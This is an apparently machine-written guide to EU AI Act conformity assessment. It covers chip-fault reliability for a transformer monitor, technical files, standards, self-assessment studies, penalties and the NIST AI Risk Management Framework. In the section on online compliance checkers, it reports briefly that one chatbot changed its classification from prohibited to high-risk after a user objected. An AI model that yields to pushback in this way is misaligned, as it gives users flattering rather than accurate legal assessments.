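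Reloading is much less effective against false disconnections, because a corruption that makes healthy readings look dangerous usually opens the breakers at once. If 1% of corruptions did this, 1,000 monitors with the worse chip would cause about 88 false disconnections in 20 years, however often they reloaded. The supervisor that checks for normal readings would help, as would requiring a matching result from a second chip before the breakers open.

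### Where the evidence goes in the file

Annex IV has no heading for hardware reliability, but each piece of evidence fits under an existing one.

| Evidence | Place in Annex IV |
|---|---|
| Firmware version | Point 1(c) |
| Chip, memory type and error correction | Point 1(e) |
| Lifetime, temperature limits and maintenance, in the instructions for use | Point 1(h) |
| Reasons for the choice of safe state | Point 2(b) |
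| How the weight check, supervisor and network fit together | Point 2(c) |
| Injection plan, logs and signed test reports | Point 2(g) |
| Chip faults as a source of risk | Point 3 |
| Why the firm counts silent misses and false trips separately | Point 4 |
| Failure-rate calculation and the decision to accept the risk | Point 5 |
| Changes of chip or firmware | Point 6 |
| Functional safety standards applied | Point 7 |
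| Plan for counting corrupted weights in service | Point 9 |

The calculation belongs in point 5 because it supports a decision about risk. The tests behind it belong in point 2(g), where reports need a date and the signature of the person responsible. An inspector should be able to trace the 4% from the risk assessment to the test report and then to the log of individual injections, and to trace the 500 FIT to a supplier's document with its own date and conditions.

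The customer sees only the instructions for use. The monitor's instructions might state that it lasts 15 years at up to 60 °C, that it checks and reloads its weights every day, and that the grid company must replace it after a second failed check in one month. A reload that someone has to start by hand is a maintenance measure under Article 13(3)(e), and the instructions must state how often to do it. AESIA expects deployers who install a system on their own premises to follow such instructions exactly, but the provider shouldn't assume that they will. An automatic reload is a stronger measure under Article 9(5) than one that depends on a technician.

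### Getting data from the chip supplier

The firm can measure the 4% itself, but the 500 FIT has to come largely from the company that makes the chip. Article 25(4) gives the firm some support by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to this list of supplied items and made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under Article 99(4).

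A chip built into the monitor is a component in the plain sense. A chipmaker could object that the Act's recital on the supply chain takes its examples from model development and doesn't mention hardware. It could also argue that the new fines don't apply to it, because they cover "providers and operators" and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include a company that only supplies parts. Until a court or the Commission clarifies this, the firm making the monitor should assume that it carries most of the legal risk if the agreement is missing.

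The monitor's maker may have little bargaining power, especially if it buys a few thousand chips a year from a distributor, because a large manufacturer is unlikely to negotiate a special contract for so few. The practical solution is to choose the chip partly for its documentation. Manufacturers that sell to the car industry often supply failure rates and a safety manual for parts intended for ISO 26262 projects, and the monitor's maker can buy the same parts.

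Whether it negotiates or chooses from a catalogue, the firm should look for these items:

- Failure rates in FIT, separately for memory and logic and for transient and permanent faults
- The definition of failure and the share of errors that the chip corrects, reports or misses
- The method behind the figures, such as beam tests, returned parts or a calculation
- The temperature, voltage and altitude to which the figures apply, since neutron radiation increases with height
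- The expected lifetime under those conditions
- Access to the chip's own error counters
- Advance notice of new chip versions, factories and firmware, and of newly discovered defects

The calculation depends most on how failure is defined, because the 500 FIT figure must include silent corruption and exclude bit flips that the memory corrects.

Article 25(4) does not apply to suppliers who make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Open-source software that runs the network on the chip would be exempt, so the firm has to test that software itself or pay someone to support it.

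Suppose a company sold a program that classifies sensor readings for routine maintenance, and the monitor's maker turned it into a device that disconnects transformers. The maker would become the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 25(2) would require the original company to give the maker sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original company clearly specified that nobody should turn its program into a high-risk system, so the maker should check for such a clause before building on the program.

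### Cloud hardware

The provider of the applicant-ranking program may not know which chip runs it, because cloud companies offer classes of machine, move work between machines and replace hardware without asking their customers. For point 1(e) of Annex IV, the provider can describe the class of machine, the type of processor and the memory protection it has reserved, and state which alternatives it has tested.

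The recruitment checklist includes questions about which in-house or rented hardware supported each stage and whether outside vendors report on resource usage. Usage reports show how much computing the provider bought, not whether the results were correct. The provider should also ask the cloud company to commit to keeping error correction switched on, giving notice before it changes the machine class, and sharing information about any machine it withdraws for giving wrong results. The legal argument is simpler here than for a chip because a cloud company is a supplier of services under Article 25(4). However, a small customer may again have to accept standard terms.

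The provider can check the results without the cloud company's help by having a second machine rescore a random sample of applicants and comparing the scores. Suppose a defective server corrupts 2% of its scores. The chance that *n* rechecked scores include no errors is 0.98ⁿ, so the provider must recheck 149 scores from that server for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. If it rechecks one applicant in 100, the server will have scored about 14,900 applicants by then. That may be acceptable if the provider keeps the inputs and can rescore everyone before employers send out rejections.

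The comparison needs some tolerance. Different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two healthy machines can give slightly different scores. The provider should first measure this normal variation, then investigate only gaps that exceed it or change who makes the shortlist.

### When the chip changes

A substation monitor may stay in production longer than the chip it uses. If the chip's manufacturer discontinues it, the monitor's maker must decide how much of the reliability evidence still applies to the replacement chip.

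The old failure rates do not apply to the new chip, because they depend on the chip's circuits and manufacturing process. The 4% may still be a fair estimate if the new chip stores the same weights in the same number format, because a software campaign tests the network more than the hardware. If the new chip uses 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, the firm has to repeat the campaign. It also has to repeat the accuracy tests, because rounding alone could change decisions close to the trip setting.

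In AESIA's staff promotion example, the provider sets minimum hardware specifications and tests every version against them on production hardware before release. It measures how long each evaluation takes and how many the system can complete per second, and keeps recording both once the system is in use. The monitor's maker could follow the same routine and add the weight check and a short injection campaign, so that no new chip or firmware reaches customers before both have been run.

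The firm can also prepare for the change by testing both chips before its first assessment, including both sets of results, and describing the switch as a pre-determined change. Replacing one chip with the other later should be much easier to defend than introducing an untested chip, which could count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment.

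## Preparing the file and completing the assessment

Once the provider has its risk assessment, test reports and hardware evidence, it must assemble them into a technical file, check them against Articles 8 to 15 and sign a declaration that the system complies. The provider has to justify more of its own choices when it has fewer standards to rely on.

### Which standards exist

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, and only one area has a finished standard. The table is based on the July 2026 list from Portail Qualité, with DIN's dates for risk management, accuracy and robustness.

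| Area | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, German comment period ended 11 November 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 (data sets), prEN 18283 (bias) | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
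| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only if it is cited in the Official Journal. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), an announcement that the Estonian standards body took from CEN-CENELEC, calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act but mentions no such citation. The standard is harmonised in the sense that the Commission requested it. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which dates from shortly before the standard was published, marks it "Not Harmonized".

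The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows EN 18286 should therefore check that it has been cited there before claiming the presumption of conformity in its file. A citation would give that presumption only for Article 17, on quality management.

### The accelerated procedure and its critics

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then comment on each draft before the usual public enquiry. If a draft passes the enquiry, the standards bodies skip the formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for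 the next version. A provider may therefore have to use a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The accuracy and robustness standards will almost certainly miss the target, since their projects began only in August. EN 18286 took about ten months to go from enquiry draft to publication. If the risk management standard, prEN 18228, moves at roughly the same pace, it would appear around July 2027, leaving the Commission about five months to review and cite it before the rules for Annex III apply. Skipping the vote could save some time.

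Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how JTC 21 writes the standards. It objects that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for and that a few large companies dominate the committee. It argues that because the standards have legal effects, their drafting should be as open as other EU lawmaking. CEN-CENELEC answer such criticism by saying that the committee's membership is the widest ever in European AI standardisation.

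In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the results. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But when the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. It also believes the standards bodies should decide the technical content, as long as a standard meets the legal requirements.

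The complaint about affiliations is strong because a standard can settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as who decides which risks are acceptable. The Commission's review can catch a standard that fails to cover the law, but it is less likely to catch one that covers the law in a way that suits the people who wrote it. This matters to providers for a practical reason: the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A provider whose file contains only a statement that it followed the standard would then have little evidence of compliance.

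### Working without a cited standard

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a fallback, but only if it doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A recital of the Omnibus lists these specifications among the measures that are also late. They give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least as good, whereas one that departs from a standard only has to meet the Act's requirements.

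Many companies hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The European Commission does not accept this standard as a substitute for the quality management system that the Act requires, because their goals and definitions differ. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its use of AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the draft of EN 18286 defines quality as complying with every duty that the Act places on providers. An annex to the draft compares the two standards clause by clause, so a certified company can see which of its procedures it can keep.

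A high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, under a paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 42. It still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements.

For everything else, the provider has to build its own argument. The monitor's maker could proceed like this for each requirement:

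1. Write down how it interprets the requirement for this product, for example what "resilient" means for a device that disconnects transformers.
2. Choose the best available method, such as a draft European standard, an international standard or published research.
3. Record the version and the clauses it followed, because a draft may change.
4. Link the method to the evidence that it worked.
5. Compare the file with the final standard when it appears, and close any gaps.

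This argument belongs under point 7 of Annex IV. Following a draft standard gives no presumption of conformity, but an inspector will find it hard to call a method unreasonable if it closely resembles the standard that is later published.

### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before marketing the system. Annex IV sets the minimum contents under nine points. For the applicant-ranking program, they might look like this:

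| Point | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description | Ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs, version 2.3, with instructions for employers |
| 2 | Design, data, development and testing | Where the training CVs came from, who labelled them, signed test reports |
| 3 | Performance, limits and human oversight | Accuracy for women over 55, and how a recruiter can reject a ranking |
| 4 | Why the metrics are suitable | Why it counts good applicants it ranks too low |
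| 5 | Risk management | The risk table and the decision on residual risk |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | What changed between versions 2.2 and 2.3 |
| 7 | Standards, or the solutions used instead | EN 18286, and the provider's own method for accuracy |
| 8 | EU declaration of conformity | A copy, which the provider adds last |
| 9 | Monitoring after sale | A plan to compare rankings across groups every quarter |

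Point 2 is by far the longest. It requires the reasons for the main design choices, what the system optimises, the assumptions about the people it will assess, and any trade-offs the provider made to comply. For example, if the provider accepted a loss of two percentage points in the ranking program's overall accuracy to narrow a gap between men and women, it should explain why under this point. The provider must also describe any models or tools it took from others and how it changed them.

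A manufacturer whose product falls under a Section A law, such as the maker of the software that marks tumours, keeps one file for both that law and the Act. According to INNOQ's *Article Browser*, an IT consultancy's summary of the Act, providers must keep the technical and quality management documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The staff who wrote the files may leave in that time, which is a good reason to write down even what everyone on the team currently knows.

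Small and medium-sized companies can provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The European Union extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. A company that chooses this option must use the Commission's form, and notified bodies must accept it. The Omnibus sets no deadline for the Commission to produce the form, so a company shouldn't wait for it. The form can shorten the description, but the company still needs the same tests and risk assessment.

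### The quality management system

The quality management system under Article 17 covers how the company works, while the technical documentation covers one product. The provider must set out the system in written policies, procedures and instructions. The article lists thirteen aspects, including a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, dealing with authorities, keeping records, and deciding who is responsible for what.

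If an engineer at the monitor's maker finds that a new version of the network misses a fault the old one caught, the system should already specify who can stop the release, who investigates and where they record the result. Otherwise, a sales manager with a delivery date to meet may decide whether to release it.

Article 17 lets companies adapt these procedures to their size, as long as the product is equally safe. A firm of 12 people doesn't need a separate audit department, but someone other than the author should check each test report. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies meet some parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. Before, only microenterprises could do this, and small mid-caps still can't. The Commission still has to specify in guidelines which parts can be simplified.

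Medical device makers and others with a quality system under product law can add the AI procedures to that system. The draft of EN 18286 explicitly allows this. It also covers the rest of Article 17, with clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems and consulting affected people about fundamental rights.

### How to judge a file

A file can cover every heading in Annex IV and still provide little evidence that the system complies with the Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), by a team from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, offers a more demanding way to examine a file. It groups the Act's duties under 11 requirements, divides these into 48 smaller ones and matches them with 66 checks.

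Each check is either a *control*, which concerns the provider's procedures and records, or a *test*, which measures how the system behaves. Each check applies to one or more of the data, the model, the provider's processes and the final product. For robustness, the tests include stress testing, detecting drift and injecting faults. The controls include backup components and a way to hand over to a person.

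Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Human oversight, accountability, quality management and record-keeping have no tests. A provider could therefore complete four-fifths of the list without measuring how its system performs. An inspector should ask for a test wherever one is possible. For example, the firm could check that staff can switch off the monitor by timing several grid operators during a simulated false alarm.

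The list also contains items that the Act doesn't require of providers, such as an independent ethics committee. By design, it omits functional safety standards, including IEC 61508, so the monitor's maker would have to add its own failure-rate calculation.

Buscemi and colleagues apply their list to a system from Scania, the Swedish truck maker, that monitors a vehicle's internal data network for signs of a cyberattack. The results show that the method is useful, but also that a reader can easily overestimate a completed table. Some entries describe finished work, such as testing early models under heavy simulated traffic and subjecting the system to artificial attacks. Others are instructions, such as to monitor for changes in network traffic and to ensure that the system can fall back on simpler rules. The entry on validation calls for detection rates and response times but gives no figures,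 and the table omits fault injection.

The case is also a weak example of a legal assessment. Buscemi and colleagues classify the system as high-risk, but vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 8 to 15 don't apply directly to the system. The table works better as a plan for collecting evidence, which is reasonable for a project still under way.

An inspector can avoid confusing plans with results by sorting every entry in a file by what it actually proves. For the ranking program, using the test figures from earlier, part of the result might look like this:

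| Claim | Evidence in the file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The program is accurate | Signed test report, 90% correct for 2,000 applicants | Supported, if the report covers the version on sale |
| It is equally accurate for older women | 36 correct out of 40 | Too few cases to tell |
| Recruiters can reject a ranking | A screenshot of the "reject" button | Shows that the button exists, not that recruiters use it |
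| The provider will notice drift | "We will monitor performance" | A plan with no metric, limit or responsible person |
| The program logs every ranking | Logs from 100 trial runs, all complete | Supported for normal operation, not for crashes |

Only the first and last claims have real support, although the file has an entry for all five. The provider can fix the second by testing more applicants and the fourth by completing its plan, but it has to watch recruiters at work to fix the third.

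### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, the procedure for both the ranking program and the monitor, is surprisingly short. The provider must do three things:

1. Verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets Articles 8 to 15.
3. Verify that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with the documentation.

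The third step is the easiest to neglect. The monitor's maker should check that the network on the chips it ships is identical to the one it tested, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. It should also check that the test plan is older than the test results, and that monitors in the field can send the error counts that the monitoring plan relies on.

Annex VI doesn't require the provider to send the file to anyone or to use an assessor who had no part in the development. A careful firm will still choose someone who didn't build the system and let that person refuse to approve it. It should also record the problems the assessor found. A file that shows no failed test in three years of development is less convincing than one that shows several failures and how the firm dealt with them.

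### Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. A company that sells face recognition for stadium gates would apply to one body and declare that it hasn't applied to another at the same time. This stops companies from applying to several bodies at once and choosing the most lenient decision.

The body's access to the product increases as its doubts do:

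- It reads the technical documentation and, as far as necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and test data, including remotely.
- It can ask for more evidence or more tests.
- If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it carries out suitable tests itself.
- As a last resort, it can request access to the model and its parameters. It must give reasons and must first have exhausted all other reasonable ways to check the system.

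The last condition protects trade secrets but limits what an assessor can discover independently. For example, an assessor without the model's weights can't change individual weights to imitate memory errors, but it can ask the company to run that test and demand the logs.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again, and the body must explain what was wrong with the data. The body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the product during these audits.

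Only parts of Annex VII apply to products under Section A, such as the tumour software, including the rules on access to data and models and on retraining. In the Omnibus, the European Union added the assessment and regular auditing of the quality management system.

### What happens when developers assess themselves

There is little evidence yet on how well self-assessment works under the Act. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe one of the few complete attempts in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They rebuilt the facial emotion recognition software from an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's expression, then assessed it using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

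The original model chose the right one of four emotions in 53.88% of cases. The team then found that its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. Its *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model divides its confidence among the options, was 1.38, just below the maximum for four options of ln 4, or about 1.386. Nobody had noticed the low confidence from the original documentation, which reported mainly accuracy.

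The team built a larger network, added training images and labelled the faces by sex, race and age. The new model reached these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model now met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, with accuracy above the 60% minimum. But accuracy was only 45.61% for people over 70. The team accepted this because it found no more training images of older people and because older people were not the installation's main audience. It also accepted a gap of 7.85 points between racial groups but did not give a limit for such gaps.

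The higher confidence is also a mixed result. A model that is right 68% of the time should be about 68% confident, so if the 78.7% confidence figure covers all the new model's answers, the model is overconfident by about ten points. An outside assessor might well have asked about this and might have insisted that the instructions exclude people over 70.

The assessment covered only two of the catalogue's six areas, and Autischer and colleagues say it doesn't amount to compliance with the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and a provider would also need a quality management system, monitoring after sale and the formal procedure. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, so its provider couldn't use internal control without cited standards or common specifications. The study is still good evidence that a structured self-assessment can improve a product, although the developers judged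 their own weak spots rather generously.

### Online compliance checkers

Small companies may turn to a free website for help. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) selected 12 such tools from 45 they had found. They put six invented cases, including a program that screens CVs, through the eight that use questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

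Ten of the 12 tools addressed whether a system is high-risk under Article 6. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which involve most of the work. None checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13–23% in the collections of text that Tao and colleagues used for comparison. The Commission's checker was among the worst, at 83%. Some hedging is justified, because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have. But a useful report would name the missing fact and explain how it changes the answer.

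Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and can give users a false sense of compliance. They selected the tools in September 2025, before the Omnibus, so a provider should check that a tool uses the amended definitions and dates. A tool's report can help a provider decide what to read next, but it doesn't belong in the technical file as evidence.

### The case for and against self-assessment

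The best argument for internal control is that the provider knows its system better than anyone else and can fix what it finds. Autischer and colleagues discovered the low confidence because they could run the model, and then rebuilt it. Outside assessment also costs money and takes time, and there may not be enough qualified notified bodies. EU lawmakers gave a similar reason in a recital of the original Act. They limited outside assessment of AI systems unrelated to products, at least at first, because certifiers had experience mainly with product safety.

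The provider also has a strong incentive to pass its own product, and it chooses the metrics and pass marks. In most other industries that allow self-assessment, a detailed standard limits these choices. The EU has extended self-assessment to AI before such standards exist for AI.

Supporters of self-assessment can point out that authorities may inspect any file later and impose heavy fines. This threat deters providers less when the harm is hard to notice. If the monitor fails to disconnect a faulty transformer, the resulting fire will be investigated, but older applicants whom the ranking program unfairly places at the bottom each receive an ordinary rejection, so nobody investigates. Self-assessment is therefore weakest for systems that affect fundamental rights, although the Act relies on it for nearly all of those in Annex III.

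Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the Annex VII procedure to any of the other seven areas in Annex III without a new law, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until then, a provider of a hiring or credit system can pay an independent expert to review the system's results for different groups. The review has no special legal effect, but it answers the most obvious objection to the file, which is that the provider assessed its own system.

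### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, lists the standards or common specifications used, names any notified body and confirms that the system complies with the Act and other applicable EU laws. The provider makes the declaration under its sole responsibility, even if a notified body issued a certificate or a consultant gave advice. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years.

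The provider then adds the CE marking. The monitor's maker can print it on the housing. The ranking program exists only as software, so its provider can use a digital marking that customers can easily find in the program or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking.

Providers of Annex III systems must also register before marketing. The ranking program is registered in the public EU database. Systems for police, migration and border control are registered in a non-public section of the database, and critical infrastructure systems such as the monitor are registered nationally instead. Residents near the substation may therefore be unable to find out that the monitor exists.

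### When a change requires a new assessment

A *substantial modification*, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer. For the monitor, some changes are easier to classify than others:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the display | No |
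| Retrain the network within limits set in the first assessment | No |
| Replace the network with a different design | Probably, unless the firm planned and tested it beforehand |
| Lower the trip setting below the documented range | Probably, because it changes both missed faults and false disconnections |
| Sell the monitor for high-voltage cables too | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

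It is unclear whether an improvement "affects" compliance. A new version might catch more faults overall but miss one type that the old version caught. A recital of the original Act calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, which is stricter than the definition. The firm can't know the effect without testing, so it should repeat its main tests after every change to the network and record why it did or didn't start a new assessment.

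Providers save the most work by planning changes in advance. Point 2(f) of Annex IV lets them describe these *pre-determined changes* in the technical documentation. The monitor's maker could write that it will retrain the network twice a year with new recordings, keep the same sensors and network design, and release a new version only if it catches every fault the previous one caught without causing more false disconnections. A statement such as "We may improve the model from time to time" would be too vague to count as a plan.

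Article 43(4) expressly exempts such changes only for systems that continue to learn after release. If the firm retrains the network itself, the changes are exempt because the definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment.

If a grid company retrains the monitor on its own data and this amounts to a substantial modification, the company becomes the provider and must carry out the assessment. The firm's contract should specify which settings customers may change. If a notified body issued a certificate under Annex VII, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance. The body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough.

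### Penalties

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and member states lay down the detailed rules.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Most duties of providers, including the assessment itself | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

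The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. In the Omnibus, the European Union extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. If a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million sold the ranking program without assessing it, the fine could reach €3 million, compared with €15 million for a large company with the same turnover.

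For systems the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus added periodic penalties for companies that refuse, for example, to submit to an inspection or correct a breach. The penalty is up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of refusal, so a company with an average daily turnover of €1 million could owe up to €50,000 a day. A company can also offer binding commitments to fix the problem, and the Office can then close the case.

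A provider may lose more from an order to withdraw its product than from a fine. Authorities can order the withdrawal of a system that breaks the rules, and they can demand changes to one that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The monitor's maker could therefore have to recall every unit after a fire, even with a complete file and a valid declaration.

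## What the US National AI Initiative Act asks for

Most of the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 organises federal research, education and advice on AI. The Act sets no requirements that a developer must meet before selling an AI system, so no authority can fine a company for ignoring it. Congress included it in the yearly defence authorisation law, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The part closest to the EU AI Act is section 5301, which gives tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

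### What section 5301 requires and allows

Section 5301 appears in Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code as section 278h-1. It uses "shall" for tasks that NIST or its director must carry out and "may" for optional ones.

| Paragraph | Verb | Task |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Shall | Support the development of a risk-mitigation framework for deploying AI, and of standards for trustworthy AI and for bias tests |
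| (b) | May | Support research, best practices and voluntary standards |
| (c) | Shall | Work to develop a voluntary risk management framework and update it periodically |
| (d) | Shall | Take part in developing AI standards |
| (e), (f) | Shall | Develop guidance on sharing data and documenting data sets |
| (g) | May | Set up testbeds |

Paragraph (a) of section 5301 requires NIST to support the development of a risk-mitigation framework, but a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the section. The section doesn't define high-risk AI or provide for any approval, filing or penalty. People sometimes misread the Act as requiring companies to assess the risks of high-risk AI or to evaluate it before deployment, perhaps because "shall", "risk-mitigation framework" and "deploying" appear close together in paragraph (a).

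The rest of the Act follows the same pattern. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires the President to run the Initiative, an interagency committee to plan federal research, and outside experts to advise them. AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the Act as applying primarily to the government.

The Initiative ends on 1 January 2031. NIST's tasks under section 5301 will probably continue, because Congress wrote them into the separate law that governs NIST and gave them no end date. Congress authorised funding for them only up to fiscal year 2025, when the limit was $93.7 million.

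Under paragraph (b), NIST may support best practices and voluntary standards, which "may include" advanced chips and hardware designed for AI. The same list covers safety and robustness, verification, auditing, and documentation of models and systems. NIST doesn't have to do this work, and if it does, it doesn't have to cover any particular topic on the list. The US Act therefore names chips without requiring anyone to test them, whereas Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act sets a binding resilience requirement for high-risk systems without naming chips.

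Congress added the testbeds in 2022. They can be used to examine conditions that lead AI systems to fail or malfunction, so one could be used to study how chip faults affect a neural network. NIST's own summary, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, lists the testbeds among the things the 2022 law "directs" the agency to do, but the U.S. Code uses "may", so the summary makes the law look stricter than it is.

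Paragraph (c) gave NIST two years to develop the voluntary framework together with other public and private organisations. The framework has to:

- provide standards, methods and procedures for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks
- define aspects of trustworthiness, such as safety, robustness and verification
- include case studies
- align with international standards where appropriate
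- incorporate voluntary standards and good industry practice
- avoid requiring specific technology products or services

Under the last point, NIST could recommend that AI systems detect memory errors, but it couldn't require a particular company's chip.

### The framework NIST wrote

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the date Congress had set. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as intended for voluntary use. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, as its AI lead told Congress later that year (Tabassi, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*), so it could hardly have made the framework mandatory.

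NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out 72 outcomes under four functions:

| Function | Outcomes | Subject | Example for the transformer monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, training and suppliers | Decide who can stop a release |
| Map | 18 | Purpose, setting, benefits and possible harms | Describe the substation, the relays and the effects of a blackout |
| Measure | 22 | Tests and other ways to track risks | Measure missed faults and false disconnections |
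| Manage | 13 | Decisions on risks, and plans for failures | Decide whether to sell the monitor |

An organisation can work towards all 72 outcomes or choose the ones that suit it. NIST says they are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. A firm that claims to "follow the NIST framework" may have done a great deal or very little, so a customer should ask which outcomes it chose.

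### What Measure says about testing

Under Measure, AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation". This is advice, but some of the outcomes are quite specific:

- **Measure 1.3:** independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers, take part in regular assessments.
- **Measure 2.3:** the organisation measures performance in conditions similar to those in which customers will use the system.
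- **Measure 2.5:** it demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply to other conditions.
- **Measure 2.6:** it demonstrates that the system is safe, can fail safely and has a residual risk within the organisation's tolerance.

Manage 1.1 then calls for a decision on whether deployment should proceed.

The framework goes further than the EU's internal control procedure in two ways. Annex VI lets the people who built a system assess it, whereas Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who did not build it. Map also covers the system's benefits, which Ebers criticises the EU AI Act for leaving out. The monitor's maker could record how many accidents the device would prevent as well as how many it might fail to prevent.

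The framework is more lenient about how much risk is acceptable. It refers to the organisation's own risk tolerance, and no authority can reject the level a company chooses. It also lists transferring a risk as a possible response, so insurance against lawsuits would count, as it can under ISO 31000 but not under Article 9.

Like Article 15, the framework sets no minimum scores. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement, but recommends that every accuracy figure come with a realistic test set and details of the method. Tabassi told Congress that accuracy alone can't show whether deploying a system is justified, and that the tolerance for error should fall as the possible harm rises.

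### How it treats reliability

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for all other aspects of trustworthiness. Following an international standard, it defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A firm can't apply this definition until it has specified the task, the period and the conditions, all of which are missing from a claim like "the monitor is 99.9% reliable".

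The failure-rate calculation for the monitor shows how much depends on the task. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in a time *t* is

*R* = e^(−λ*t*).

Suppose the firm counts it as a failure whenever corrupted weights leave the monitor unable to detect dangerous faults. The better of the two invented chips entered this hidden state at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and the worse one at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Over a lifetime of 15 years, or 131,400 hours, the reliability is

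e^(−0.0026) ≈ 99.7% for the better chip and e^(−0.263) ≈ 76.9% for the worse one.

Reloading the weights every day doesn't improve either figure, because it ends the hidden state without preventing it. But the monitor only has to act when a transformer develops a dangerous fault, about 0.3 times in 15 years. With daily reloading, the worse chip is in the hidden state 0.0024% of the time on average. If a failure means missing a real transformer fault for this reason, its probability over 15 years is about

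0.3 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 7 in a million.

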